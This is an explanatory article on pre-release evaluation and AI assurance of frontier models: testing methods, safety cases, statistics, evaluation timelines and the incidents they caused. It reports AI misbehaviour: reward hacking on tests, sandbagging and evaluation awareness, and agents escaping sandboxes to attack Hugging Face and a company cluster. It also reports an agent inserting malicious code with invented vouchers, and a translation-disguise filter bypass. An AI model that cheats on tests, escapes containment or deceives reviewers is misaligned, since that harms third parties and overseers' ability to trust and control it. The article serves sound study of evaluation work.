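# Pre-release evaluation and AI assurance as a profession: the work, the employers and the demand

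## What pre-release evaluation and assurance are, and how they differ from red-teaming

Pre-release evaluation, also called pre-deployment evaluation, tests an AI model's capabilities, behaviour or safeguards before its developer makes it generally available. It mostly covers frontier models, the general-purpose models that are among the most capable at the time, because people understand their abilities least. The testers may work for the developer, a government or an outside organisation. They typically check whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, whether it can break into computer systems without human guidance, and whether its refusals hold when users try to get round them.

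Assurance overlaps with pre-release evaluation, but its purpose is to give a judgement that other people can rely on. An assurance provider reaches that judgement by gathering and weighing evidence on a stated claim. The word comes from accountancy, according to the UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024), and spread to cyber security and quality management before it reached AI. Red-teaming comes from adversarial security testing. A red team acts as an attacker and searches, without a fixed script, for ways a system fails. Its findings may later serve as evidence in an assurance job, which is probably one reason people confuse the two.

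### From training to release

While training a model, a developer saves copies, called checkpoints, of its parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. Outside testers often receive an early checkpoint, so they may be testing a slightly different model from the one the public gets. Britain's AI Security Institute, the state testing body, said in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (written between mid-2024 and early 2025) that it was considering doing most of its testing on earlier "proxy" models to gain time. It said that how similar a proxy must be to the final model was an open scientific question.

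OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) divides the route to release into three stages. During research, the company contains the model in sandboxes, which are computing environments closed off from the outside. During internal deployment, staff use the model while the company tests its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) and monitors it closely. During external deployment, customers use the model, and the company has to guard against misuse and misalignment at scale. A model can do harm well before external deployment. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer may keep a dangerous system for internal use only, and a test tied to a launch date would miss that system.

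A company safety framework is a developer's own set of rules for deciding when a model is too risky to train further or release. Most follow a two-stage pattern, which the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are large developers, describes in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). The company first tests whether the model crosses a capability threshold, such as giving substantial help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If it does, the company adds safeguards, tests them, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. In OpenAI's version, the Preparedness Framework, each stage produces a report. An internal safety group reviews both reports and advises the company's leaders on whether the model is safe enough to deploy, as OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains.

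Such frameworks can become outdated quickly. In August 2026 OpenAI called its original framework, largely written in December 2023, obsolete for systems that can hack autonomously, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. On 1 September the company announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model was the first to meet the framework's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability, and so needed stronger safeguards.

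When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, a document that reports the tests and safeguards. Many people still use the older term "model card". The card often summarizes outside testers' results, but it is still the developer's own account, and much of the argument for outside assessment is based on that.

### The words for testing, and who does it

Evaluation is the broadest of the terms. Brundage and colleagues use it for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation running it. They use "verification" to mean confirming that a specific claim is true, such as the amount of computing power used in training. An audit is narrower than both, because it is assurance carried out against set criteria by someone independent of the party being examined.

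Practitioners differ on how audits and evaluations relate. In a podcast interview, *Elliot Jones on the Importance and Current Limitations of AI Testing* (Frazier, Jones and Patja, 2024), Jones, then a researcher at the Ada Lovelace Institute in London, recalled that some experts treated audits as a kind of evaluation and others treated evaluations as a kind of audit. He distinguished the two by how standardised they are. In an audit, everyone knows from the start what the auditor will check, which may include a company's governance as well as its model. An evaluation can be as loose as giving an expert ten hours with a system to see what happens.

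The tests differ mainly in how closely they resemble real use, and in cost. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, separates tests of whether a model can do something from tests of whether its help makes a difference to a person. Question sets with automatic grading are of the first kind. They are cheap and can cover many topics, but a correct answer about virology does not show that a novice could use that answer. Uplift studies are of the second kind, and compare people who attempt a task with the model to people who attempt it without. They address the actual concern more directly, but they are slow and expensive, and the participants' own skill can outweigh the model's effect.

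An assessor can be the system's builder (the first party), its buyer (the second party) or neither (a third party). All three can do assurance, and the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) lists developers, deployers and specialist providers among those who can. A bank that checks a supplier's model before using it is a second party, and calls this work model validation.

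### Safety claims and safety cases

A safety claim is a specific, testable assertion about a model or its safeguards, with its conditions and limits stated. Many statements that look like safety claims don't meet this standard, such as the Frontier Model Forum's example, "this model cannot meaningfully assist with biological weapons development". A tester would need to know whom the model might assist, whether its safeguards are on, what other help it is being compared with, and how much help counts as meaningful. A testable version might be that, with its release safeguards on, the model helps people without laboratory training succeed at a named set of tasks no more than an internet search does.

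A company's claims can also be true but worthless. Brundage and colleagues imagine a company whose only claim is "we thought about safety before deploying this system", which an auditor could quickly verify. They conclude that auditors should hold companies to outside standards as well as to their own claims. That seems right, although it depends on those standards existing.

A safety case is a structured argument that combines many claims, backed by evidence, to show that a developer is adequately managing the risks of a given activity. Aviation and nuclear power have long used safety cases, but in AI they are still mostly an aspiration. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, calls them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges how hard it would be to make them as rigorous as in those industries. But it says that developers should have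 structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.

Someone who reviews a safety case checks the reasoning as much as the data. The Frontier Model Forum lists common faults: selective use of evidence, circular arguments, underestimating attackers, and treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence. Red-teaming can lead people to make the last mistake, because when a team finds no problems in a model after two weeks, a different team, other methods or more time might still reveal some.

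### Red-teaming and assurance compared

Red-teaming has no agreed definition. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) reports a lack of consensus on its scope, structure and assessment criteria, and concern among researchers that some of it is for show. In the table, as above, red-teaming means an open-ended search for failures from an attacker's point of view.

| Point | Red-teaming | Assurance |
|---|---|---|
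| Question asked | How can someone make this system fail? | Does the evidence support this claim? |
| Criteria | Loose; any serious failure counts | A claim, policy or standard, fixed beforehand |
| Coverage | Deep where the testers see promise, thin elsewhere | Enough to represent everything the claim covers |
| Independence | Helpful; a developer's own staff can also do it | Needed if outsiders are to rely on the judgement |
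| Standard of evidence | One failure that others can reproduce | Evidence for and against, sufficient for a stated degree of confidence |
| Product delivered | A list of failures, with steps to reproduce them | A reasoned judgement, with its scope and limits |

AI assurance is currently weakest on criteria. The UK government said in 2024 that "without standards we have advice, not assurance". Eighteen months later, it found that technical standards for AI systems, and for the people assuring them, were still developing. If assurance requires standards, a fair amount of what firms sell as AI assurance is advice.

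Not everyone would accept the row on coverage. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) holds that red-teaming mainly aims for a comprehensive view of a system's "harm surface", and that red teams use elaborate lists of harms and attacks to get it. The AI Security Institute reported that, in its own practice, expert red-teaming covered fewer areas than automated tests because it takes so much human effort, and that its experts usually tried each scenario only once. These accounts are compatible, because the first describes the aim and the second describes what was possible with limited resources. But even a red team that tests every category of harm does not learn how often the system fails in any of them, so its results cannot support a claim about frequency.

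Automation may narrow the gap between red-teaming and assurance. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) predicts that automated red-teaming will have to produce records that are fit for an audit and trace each finding to its repair. This is plausible because software that runs thousands of attacks can at least count the failures.

External assessors vary in how independent they are of the developer. OpenAI says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it offers to pay all its third-party assessors, that some decline, and that no payment depends on the result. It also reviews and approves what they publish, for confidentiality and factual accuracy. These arrangements don't make a finding wrong, and they hardly matter for red-teaming, because anyone with access can check whether an attack works. A favourable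 judgement is harder to check from outside, so readers have more reason to ask who paid for it and who could have blocked its publication.

A successful attack shows that a weakness exists, but a failed attack is little evidence that there is none, because the result depends on the attacker's skill. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that the most dangerous attacks may be discovered only after release. An assurance provider therefore has to say how confident it is and why, and Brundage and colleagues propose four formal levels for this purpose.

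### A worked example

Suppose a developer adds a filter to a model to block requests for help making toxic chemicals, and claims that "the safeguard stops most such requests". A tester finds that the filter lets a request through when the user disguises it as a translation exercise.

The red team records the exact wording, the model version and the settings, and checks that the trick works more than once. It tries the same disguise on related topics, rates how serious the answers are, and sends the results to the engineers. They repair the filter and the red team attacks it again with variations, all without anyone needing to know how often the filter fails.

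The assurance team's job is to measure that frequency. The tester's prompt would disprove a claim that the filter stops *all* such requests, but the claim is only that it stops most, so the team first has to get the developer to define "most". Suppose they agree on at least 95 in 100 requests of the kind that users actually send. The team then needs a random sample of those requests. It cannot add the tester's prompt to the sample as another failure, because the tester went looking for it, and a failure found that way doesn't show how common failures are.

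How large a sample? If the filter stops every request in it, 59 are enough for 95% confidence in the claim, since a filter that stopped only 95% would have a chance of 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%, of a perfect score. One failure raises the number to 93, and two raise it to 124. Suppose the team draws 300 and six get through. That is a failure rate of 2%, and an exact binomial calculation puts the upper limit, at 95% confidence, at about 3.9%. So far the claim stands. (This assumes 300 separate requests. Thirty rewordings each of ten requests would tell the team much less. It also assumes accurate grading, and with only six failures a handful of grading mistakes could change the answer.)

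The tester's discovery calls for a further sample. The team puts the translation disguise on 100 requests, and 70 get through. Against people who know the trick, then, the filter stops 30 in 100 and the claim is false. Whether it is false overall depends on the share of requests, *s*, that use the disguise:

overall failure rate = 0.02 × (1 − *s*) + 0.70 × *s*

This stays below 5% as long as *s* is below about 4.4%. If the team cautiously uses 3.9% instead of 2%, the limit on *s* falls below 2%. Nobody can promise that the share will stay that low once the trick is on the internet. The defensible judgement is that the evidence supports the claim for undisguised requests and contradicts it for disguised ones. The developer can narrow the claim or repair the filter.

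After engineers repair the filter, the assurance team has to test it again. The earlier result applied to the old filter, and if the engineers have seen the 300 requests they may have tuned the new filter to them, so the team needs to draw a new sample. Brundage and colleagues want every audit finding to state its assumptions and to lapse when they stop being true. Even after a repair, a result about single requests doesn't show how often someone who keeps trying will succeed. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have about an 18% chance of getting through at least once.

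### History up to 2024

The arrangements of these years are now history, and several of the names and terms have changed since.

OpenAI says it began using outside evaluations on early checkpoints with GPT-4, which it launched in March 2023. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit whose evaluation team later became the independent organisation METR, was among the first testers. It examined whether early versions of the model could gather resources and copy themselves without human help, and found them ineffective at this in preliminary tests.

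Governments became involved in November 2023, when Britain hosted an AI safety summit and the countries attending signed the Bletchley Declaration, which recommended safety testing and evaluation of frontier models. The British government set up its AI Safety Institute at about the same time and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Within roughly its first year, the institute had published results on four large language models, run several pre-release tests, and agreed to work jointly with a new American counterpart. This work depended on companies' consent. In August 2024 Jones described companies that did not know how much to share, or what to do when the institute showed them a bad result. Companies also had a reason not to take part, because a company that volunteered would expose flaws that its rivals shared but could keep quiet about.

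Anthropic voluntarily gave the American and British institutes early access to Claude 3.5. As Jones understood it, the American institute used its government's influence to obtain the model, and the British one supplied much of the technical skill. On 29 August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that would give it major new models before and after public release. The agreements were voluntary and gave the institute no power to stop a release.

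### OpenAI's three forms of outside work

By November 2025, OpenAI divided its work with third-party assessors into three forms. The most familiar is independent evaluation, in which an outside team tests a model with its own methods and reaches its own conclusions. For GPT-5, the areas these teams examined included offensive hacking, planning laboratory work, and scheming (covertly pursuing goals the developer did not set). Some teams tested the model both with and without its safeguards, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have answered.

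In a methodology review, the company runs the experiments, and outsiders check how it ran and interpreted them. OpenAI chose this for gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download and alter. To test whether a malicious actor could retrain the model to a dangerous level in biology or hacking, OpenAI tried to do so itself, using large-scale retraining that few organisations outside the big laboratories have the equipment to repeat. Over several weeks, the outside assessors read the methods and results and made recommendations. OpenAI changed its final procedure in response, recorded which recommendations it had adopted, and gave reasons for rejecting the rest.

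In expert probing, specialists test the model on problems from their own field. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI asked a panel of biologists and other subject experts to try their own scenarios on a "helpful-only" version, trained to answer even harmful requests. They scored how much its guidance would help a novice compared with an expert like themselves. OpenAI distinguishes this from red-teaming, a term it uses for stress-testing particular safeguards. The AI Security Institute counts very similar sessions as expert red-teaming, so when comparing two system cards, what the experts did is a better guide than the label.

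Of these, methodology review comes closest to assurance, because reviewers start from the developer's claim and check whether the evidence supports it. However, it produced recommendations to OpenAI rather than a formal opinion addressed to the public. Since November 2026, OpenAI has also had embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company, as it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

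### Whether a test can certify a model as safe

In an early account of its work, the AI Security Institute called the science of evaluation "too nascent" for independent evaluations to act as certification, meaning confident assurance that a particular system is safe. It gave three reasons. Elicitation, the effort to get a model to show its full ability, still had a long way to go before testers could say they were near the limit of what a determined user might achieve. The institute was only beginning to map how a measured skill could lead to harm in the world. There was also no shared standard for how much capability was too much.

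Testing has improved since, but later evidence mostly supports the caution. In September 2025 the UK government left the certification of AI products out of its plans for the assurance market. It was wary even of certifying the methods that assurance firms use, because a certificate might imply a consensus that did not exist. In February 2026 the International AI Safety Report, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, warned that some models can tell an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour to match, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. A larger sample does not correct for this evaluation awareness, because another 300 requests would only give the assurance team a more precise figure for how the model behaves when it recognises a test.

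## How one pre-release evaluation runs, from contract to published report

An outside evaluation of a new model usually lasts between a few days and a few weeks. On 26 June, the independent evaluator METR (2026) published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR wanted to know whether the model was good enough at software and research work to create a risk of people losing control of it. Its post documents more of the process than most, and this section uses other evaluations for the steps it leaves out.

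### Scope and contract

The developer and the evaluator first sign a contract setting out what the evaluator will test, what it will receive and who may publish the results. The contract normally comes with a non-disclosure agreement. METR worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post before it was published. METR was not paid. According to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, it takes no payment for such work, although companies give it access and free tokens, the units of text by which developers meter model use.

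The two sides should also agree on what kind of claim the results will support. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (29 May 2026) distinguishes three kinds: what a model can do when testers push it as far as they can, that one model outperforms another under equal conditions, and that safeguards withstand a given attack. Each needs a different set-up, so a team that chooses its claim after testing may find that it ran the wrong tests.

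Readers easily mistake a narrow scope for a broad one. In its 2025 report on GPT-5, METR stated that it had not assessed the model's alignment, or the risks from misuse and from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anyone who knew only that METR had tested GPT-5 might assume that it had. Misunderstandings about the test setup can do more damage. In July 2026, Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* reported that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left a test environment connected to the internet.

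### Threat model and tasks

Next, the evaluator's researchers write a threat model, which describes how a capability could lead to harm. For GPT-5, METR looked at the automation of AI research, "rogue replication" (a model copying itself and running outside anyone's control) and strategic sabotage, according to a 2025 comparison of companies by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk.

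METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model that OpenAI released in November 2025, by measuring its capabilities and checking whether the result broke with the trend of earlier models. It then extended the trend six months ahead and compared the predicted capabilities with what its threat models would require. METR's conclusion therefore also covers models OpenAI might build soon afterwards, as long as the trend doesn't steepen.

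METR's main measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. To estimate it, METR needs tasks that the best models sometimes fail, and these are becoming scarce. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), Chris Canal, head of the evaluation company EquiStamp, described a request for a harder version of a popular hacking test that would require models to exploit serious, unpublished flaws. To build it responsibly, Canal's team would have to buy such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. At those prices, most evaluators will probably keep using old tasks for longer than they should.

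### The checkpoint and the harness

OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual guardrails. METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Many evaluators get less access. Axios found that they often share one connection to the model with other testers and reach its usage cap before finishing a thorough test.

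The evaluator's engineers then build the harness, the software and tools through which the model works, and set the model's token budget. These choices can change the result a great deal. When Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) raised the budget in its simulated networks from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the top of the range. OpenAI's playbook recommends that evaluators describe a score that is still rising at the largest budget tested as a lower bound. It also reports that GPT-5.5 did better on long hacking tasks when the harness condensed earlier work to keep the relevant parts available to the model.

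For a test of safeguards, elicitation means attacking as skilfully as a real adversary could. AISI's red team used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build a custom harness that carried a successful bypass from one request to the next. Typing prompts only by hand would have tested the safeguards only against attackers who do the same.

Comparing models, by contrast, requires the same harness for all of them. Even then, the scores depend on the tasks and testing software. In January 2026, METR changed both and ran the same models again. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), its time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%.

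OpenAI asks evaluators to run at least a baseline test through Codex, because its customers are likely to use the model that way, and it gave METR a setup guide. This probably improves elicitation, but it also means evaluators learn how to get the most out of a model from the company they are checking.

### Test runs and transcripts

The harness runs the model on each task, often many at a time, and saves a transcript of each run. Researchers read the transcripts to interpret the scores, and sort the runs into real successes, real failures, cheating, refusals and broken tasks. There are usually far too many transcripts for people to read, so the researchers use other models to help. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) credits AI review of GPT-5's reasoning with catching many cases of cheating.

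AI readers also make mistakes. In August 2026, METR used about $400,000 worth of tokens to study the transcripts of a break-in by OpenAI agents, according to footnotes in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* that people discussed on the forum LessWrong. The footnotes also describe an agent that submitted malicious code under an innocent-looking label. The AI analyst summarising the case failed to make clear that this was malicious or deceptive, and a second AI analyst thought that the first had, if anything, been too harsh. Evaluators therefore still need people to read a sample of the transcripts, including some that the AI reader passed as harmless.

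### Contamination and broken tasks

A high score may reflect contamination, meaning that the model saw the tasks or their answers during training, or found them online during the test. Amin Karbasi, a chief AI scientist at Cisco, told Axios that if every model scores 95% on a benchmark, companies may be training on it. The models may also have become capable enough to solve nearly all the tasks, and evaluators can't tell which explanation is right from the score alone. The best protection is to write new tasks and keep them private. Evaluators can also check whether a model knows details of a task that it hasn't been shown, such as the name of a file. If it does, it has probably seen the task before.

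Broken tasks usually make a model look weaker than it is. The answer key may be wrong, a file may be missing, or the grader may require something that isn't in the instructions. Refusals also lower the score, and OpenAI recommends reporting how many runs they affected. An evaluator who sees only the final percentage can't tell these problems from a lack of ability.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means getting a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task. During METR's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions for one task that revealed information about the secret tests, and in another it extracted source code containing the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested on the same harness. METR then had to decide how to score the runs with cheating, and its time-horizon estimate depended heavily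 on that decision.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

None of these treatments is satisfactory. A model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly, so counting the run as a failure can understate its ability. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the run left METR without data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

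METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion may well be right, but relying on scores from OpenAI makes it less independent than the tests were.

Evaluators can at least show how much their judgement changes a result. METR's first estimate for an earlier model, GPT-5.4, was about 13 hours. After people reviewed the model's successes and METR disqualified those that came from reward hacking, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

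### Deliberate underperformance and evaluation awareness

A model might also do badly on purpose, which evaluators call sandbagging. To test for this, the evaluator Apollo Research gave GPT-5.5 context indicating that a high score might lead its developer to remove the capability or block the model's release. The model still scored 100% on both versions of one test and 99.6% on another.

The model's reasoning makes this result less reassuring. In 52% of the runs that gave the model a motive to sandbag, Apollo found moderate or stronger signs that it recognised the run as a test of its alignment, compared with 0% of the comparison runs. A model that recognises a sandbagging test may answer honestly for that reason, so the result is weak evidence of what it would do if it believed the threat to its capabilities was real.

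Evaluators can partly address this by comparing runs with and without the motive, as Apollo did, and by looking for signs of planning in the model's reasoning. For GPT-5, METR also gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist" of questions, and the answers made METR more confident that the results were not misleading. These methods depend on the company's honesty, or on the model's reasoning reflecting what it is doing.

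OpenAI had told METR about incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol concealed misbehaviour. These reports somewhat reassured METR, because they suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse misbehaviour. METR might worry more about a later model that showed much less bad behaviour, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. METR concluded that a traditional pre-release evaluation cannot settle the question without deep access to the company's internal systems.

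### What fifty failures show

Suppose that a model passes all these checks, attempts 50 different tasks of a dangerous kind and fails every one. How high could its true success rate still be? If the rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of 50 failures is (1 − *p*)⁵⁰. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 5.8%

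If a model fails all 50 trials, the evaluator still can't rule out a success rate of about 6%. With 300 failures in 300 trials, that upper bound falls to about 1%. The bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. A model with a true success rate of 1% would fail all 50 trials about 60% of the time.

A success rate of 1% can matter if attempts are cheap. At $20 an attempt, each success would cost about $2,000 on average. OpenAI's playbook therefore suggests that reports consider the expected cost of a success as well as the success rate.

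The calculation assumes independent trials, and attempts at the same task are not independent. A model that lacks a skill the task requires will probably fail all ten times. Say the 300 trials are ten attempts at each of 30 tasks. A standard approximation for the number of independent trials they are worth is

300 / (1 + 9*ρ*)

where *ρ* is the correlation between attempts at the same task. If *ρ* is 0.1, the 300 trials are worth about 158, and the upper bound is 1.9%. If it is 0.5, they are worth about 55 and the bound is 5.3%, hardly better than 50 separate tasks. If every attempt at a task always ends the same way, they are worth 30 and the bound is 9.5%. With no successes at all, the evaluator can't estimate *ρ* from the data, and has to borrow a value from easier tasks or assume a cautious one.

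Repeating a task shows how reliably a model performs it, which matters if that task is itself the danger. New tasks are more useful for supporting a general claim about ability. METR designs its confidence intervals to show how much an estimate might change with a new set of tasks, and they are wide. It estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete some tasks lasting nearly five hours, with an upper bound of over 20 hours, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. METR attributed the high upper bound to limited test data.

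### Draft findings, company review and publication

The evaluator usually sends the developer preliminary findings before release, while the company can still use them in its decision. For GPT-5, METR did so on 1 August 2025, six days before the launch, which left enough time to correct an error or add a safeguard but not to retrain the model.

The company then reviews the text. METR and OpenAI had an informal understanding that OpenAI would review the GPT-5.6 Sol post for confidential material, and METR says it changed no conclusions as a result. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". Sato, a METR staff member, wrote on LessWrong that METR had also removed material from its GPT-5 report without affecting the conclusions: details of the assurance checklist,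 some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about the interim findings.

Evaluators may publish their own reports, but OpenAI has the final say on what its system cards include about their work, according to the Future of Life Institute. An evaluator can also decline to give a judgement, as Apollo did with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 because the experiments it needed would have taken too long to develop.

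OpenAI's playbook recommends that a published report disclose:

- the claim that the evaluation is meant to support;
- enough about the tasks to show what skills or failures they test;
- the exact system, including the model, its reasoning setting, tools, harness and safeguards;
- the budget in tokens, attempts, time and money;
- the methods of elicitation, and how closely the test reflects the broader claim;
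- the validity checks, and how any confirmed problems changed the score.

OpenAI's list is good technical advice, and some of it goes against the company's own interest, since better elicitation tends to make a model look more dangerous. But the list reflects a developer's point of view. It covers the test and omits the terms on which the evaluator worked, such as how many days it had the model, who paid, and who could block publication. OpenAI also makes the details subject to "security or confidentiality concerns", which usually come from the developer. The playbook leaves open how outsiders should test for misalignment.

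### How long evaluators get

The EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. Few evaluators get that long. The Substack writer miclchen used Claude to collect the published figures for *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, and spot-checked them. The table combines some of these figures, which come from system cards and METR's own reports, with information from METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol.

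| Model and release date | Evaluator | Time |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR | Not stated |

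METR's report confirms that METR received GPT-5 four weeks (20 business days) before release, though it spent only three weeks on the evaluation. The GPT-5.5 system card gives SecureBio's dates as 2 to 9 April, or eight days, six of them weekdays. The two jobs are not directly comparable, because METR's long software tasks take more time to run than SecureBio's tests for biological risk, which partly use fixed sets of questions.

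Some testers told Axios in July 2026 that they now get days to test a model where they once had weeks. Published figures only partly support this. METR had about a week with several models before GPT-5, so GPT-5's window looks more like an exception than the old norm. Windows also vary by company. Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that its longest was between three and five weeks, and xAI reported more than five. It seems clear that a few days is too short for the work described above, particularly building a harness and reading transcripts, and that testing current models takes more of both.

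### Keeping the model inside the test

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models in sandboxes that were supposed to have no internet access. The models had reduced safeguards, as is normal in capability tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the models got out through previously unknown software flaws and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and a smaller part came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

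About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had set up without permission, and roughly 700 of them attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). They were trying to pass the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board were among those 198. Most agents already had the answer they needed, but they carried on because they had read in public material about the test that the grader would also check how they found it, which OpenAI's version of the grader didn't do.

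OpenAI had tools for monitoring chains of thought but was not running them on these tests. It estimates that its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. An internal team had noticed the message board in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand its significance.

Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported. Their account therefore leaves out 19 July, when agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own computing clusters, and the public has only OpenAI's version of that incident.

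On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that outside evaluators had also had two accidents. Staff at Irregular, a security testing company, had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the models online. The fictional target of one exercise happened to share its name with a real website, and a model broke into the real site.

The other accident was at AISI, which had allowed internet access to make its test realistic. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. A human maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

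The leak also made the test results less reliable. Some agents left accounts and instructions online that later agents used, so the 122 runs were not independent trials. For instance, GPT-5.6 Sol reused a login token that another developer's agent had left in public.

Anthropic had reported three incidents of its own on 30 July, all in an outside partner's test environment. It later searched 481 million transcripts and found four models that had reached the open internet, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes less serious cases. Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website, exploited a basic software flaw and worked around restrictions on data, sometimes on US government sites. According to IANS's *Anthropic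 says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a supposed witness's tip about a homicide in one case. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and notified the agencies.

The companies and AISI have since changed how they run tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a monitor that blocks an escape attempt as it happens, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also asks partners who test its models with reduced cyber safeguards to:

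- use a hardened sandbox with no internet access by default, and check it before every evaluation;
- have the model try to escape first, under close supervision;
- confirm that each task can be solved;
- state the limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") and not as facts about the environment, which may turn out to be false;
- monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic throughout.

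*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported that Anthropic went further in October and cut live web access for its internal evaluations. OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring in every evaluation that gives tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If the monitoring raises one of the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. AISI now requires its teams to justify internet access each time.

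These measures have drawbacks. AISI had allowed internet access because real attackers use it, and a sealed test may understate how much a model could help them. It is also difficult to confirm that a task is solvable when the test is meant to show whether a model can do something no one has done before. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that tighter sandboxes and monitoring help, but that it is hard to build a sandbox that can contain something much smarter than its builders.

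Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, argues that a misaligned model can do harm during training or internal tests. Some evaluators want outside testing to start during training for that reason. The July break-in supports their case, because OpenAI never planned to release the model that did most of the damage.

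## Evaluation teams inside AI companies and the decision to release

Under most company safety frameworks, the developer's own employees do the required testing and its leaders decide whether to release the model. The Frontier Model Forum describes outside assessors as complementing these internal teams by checking their work, trying other methods or supplying missing expertise.

### The teams and whom they answer to

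OpenAI's Preparedness team broadly covers dangerous capabilities, and its Safety Systems group covers safeguards and model behaviour. Their heads are among the officers who can propose changes to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European rules. Both teams send their reports to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from across the company, which recommends what safeguards a model needs. Neither team decides on a release. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version), the company's leadership can approve or reject the panel's recommendations. The board's Safety and Security Committee, the only one of these bodies outside the company's management, oversees those decisions.

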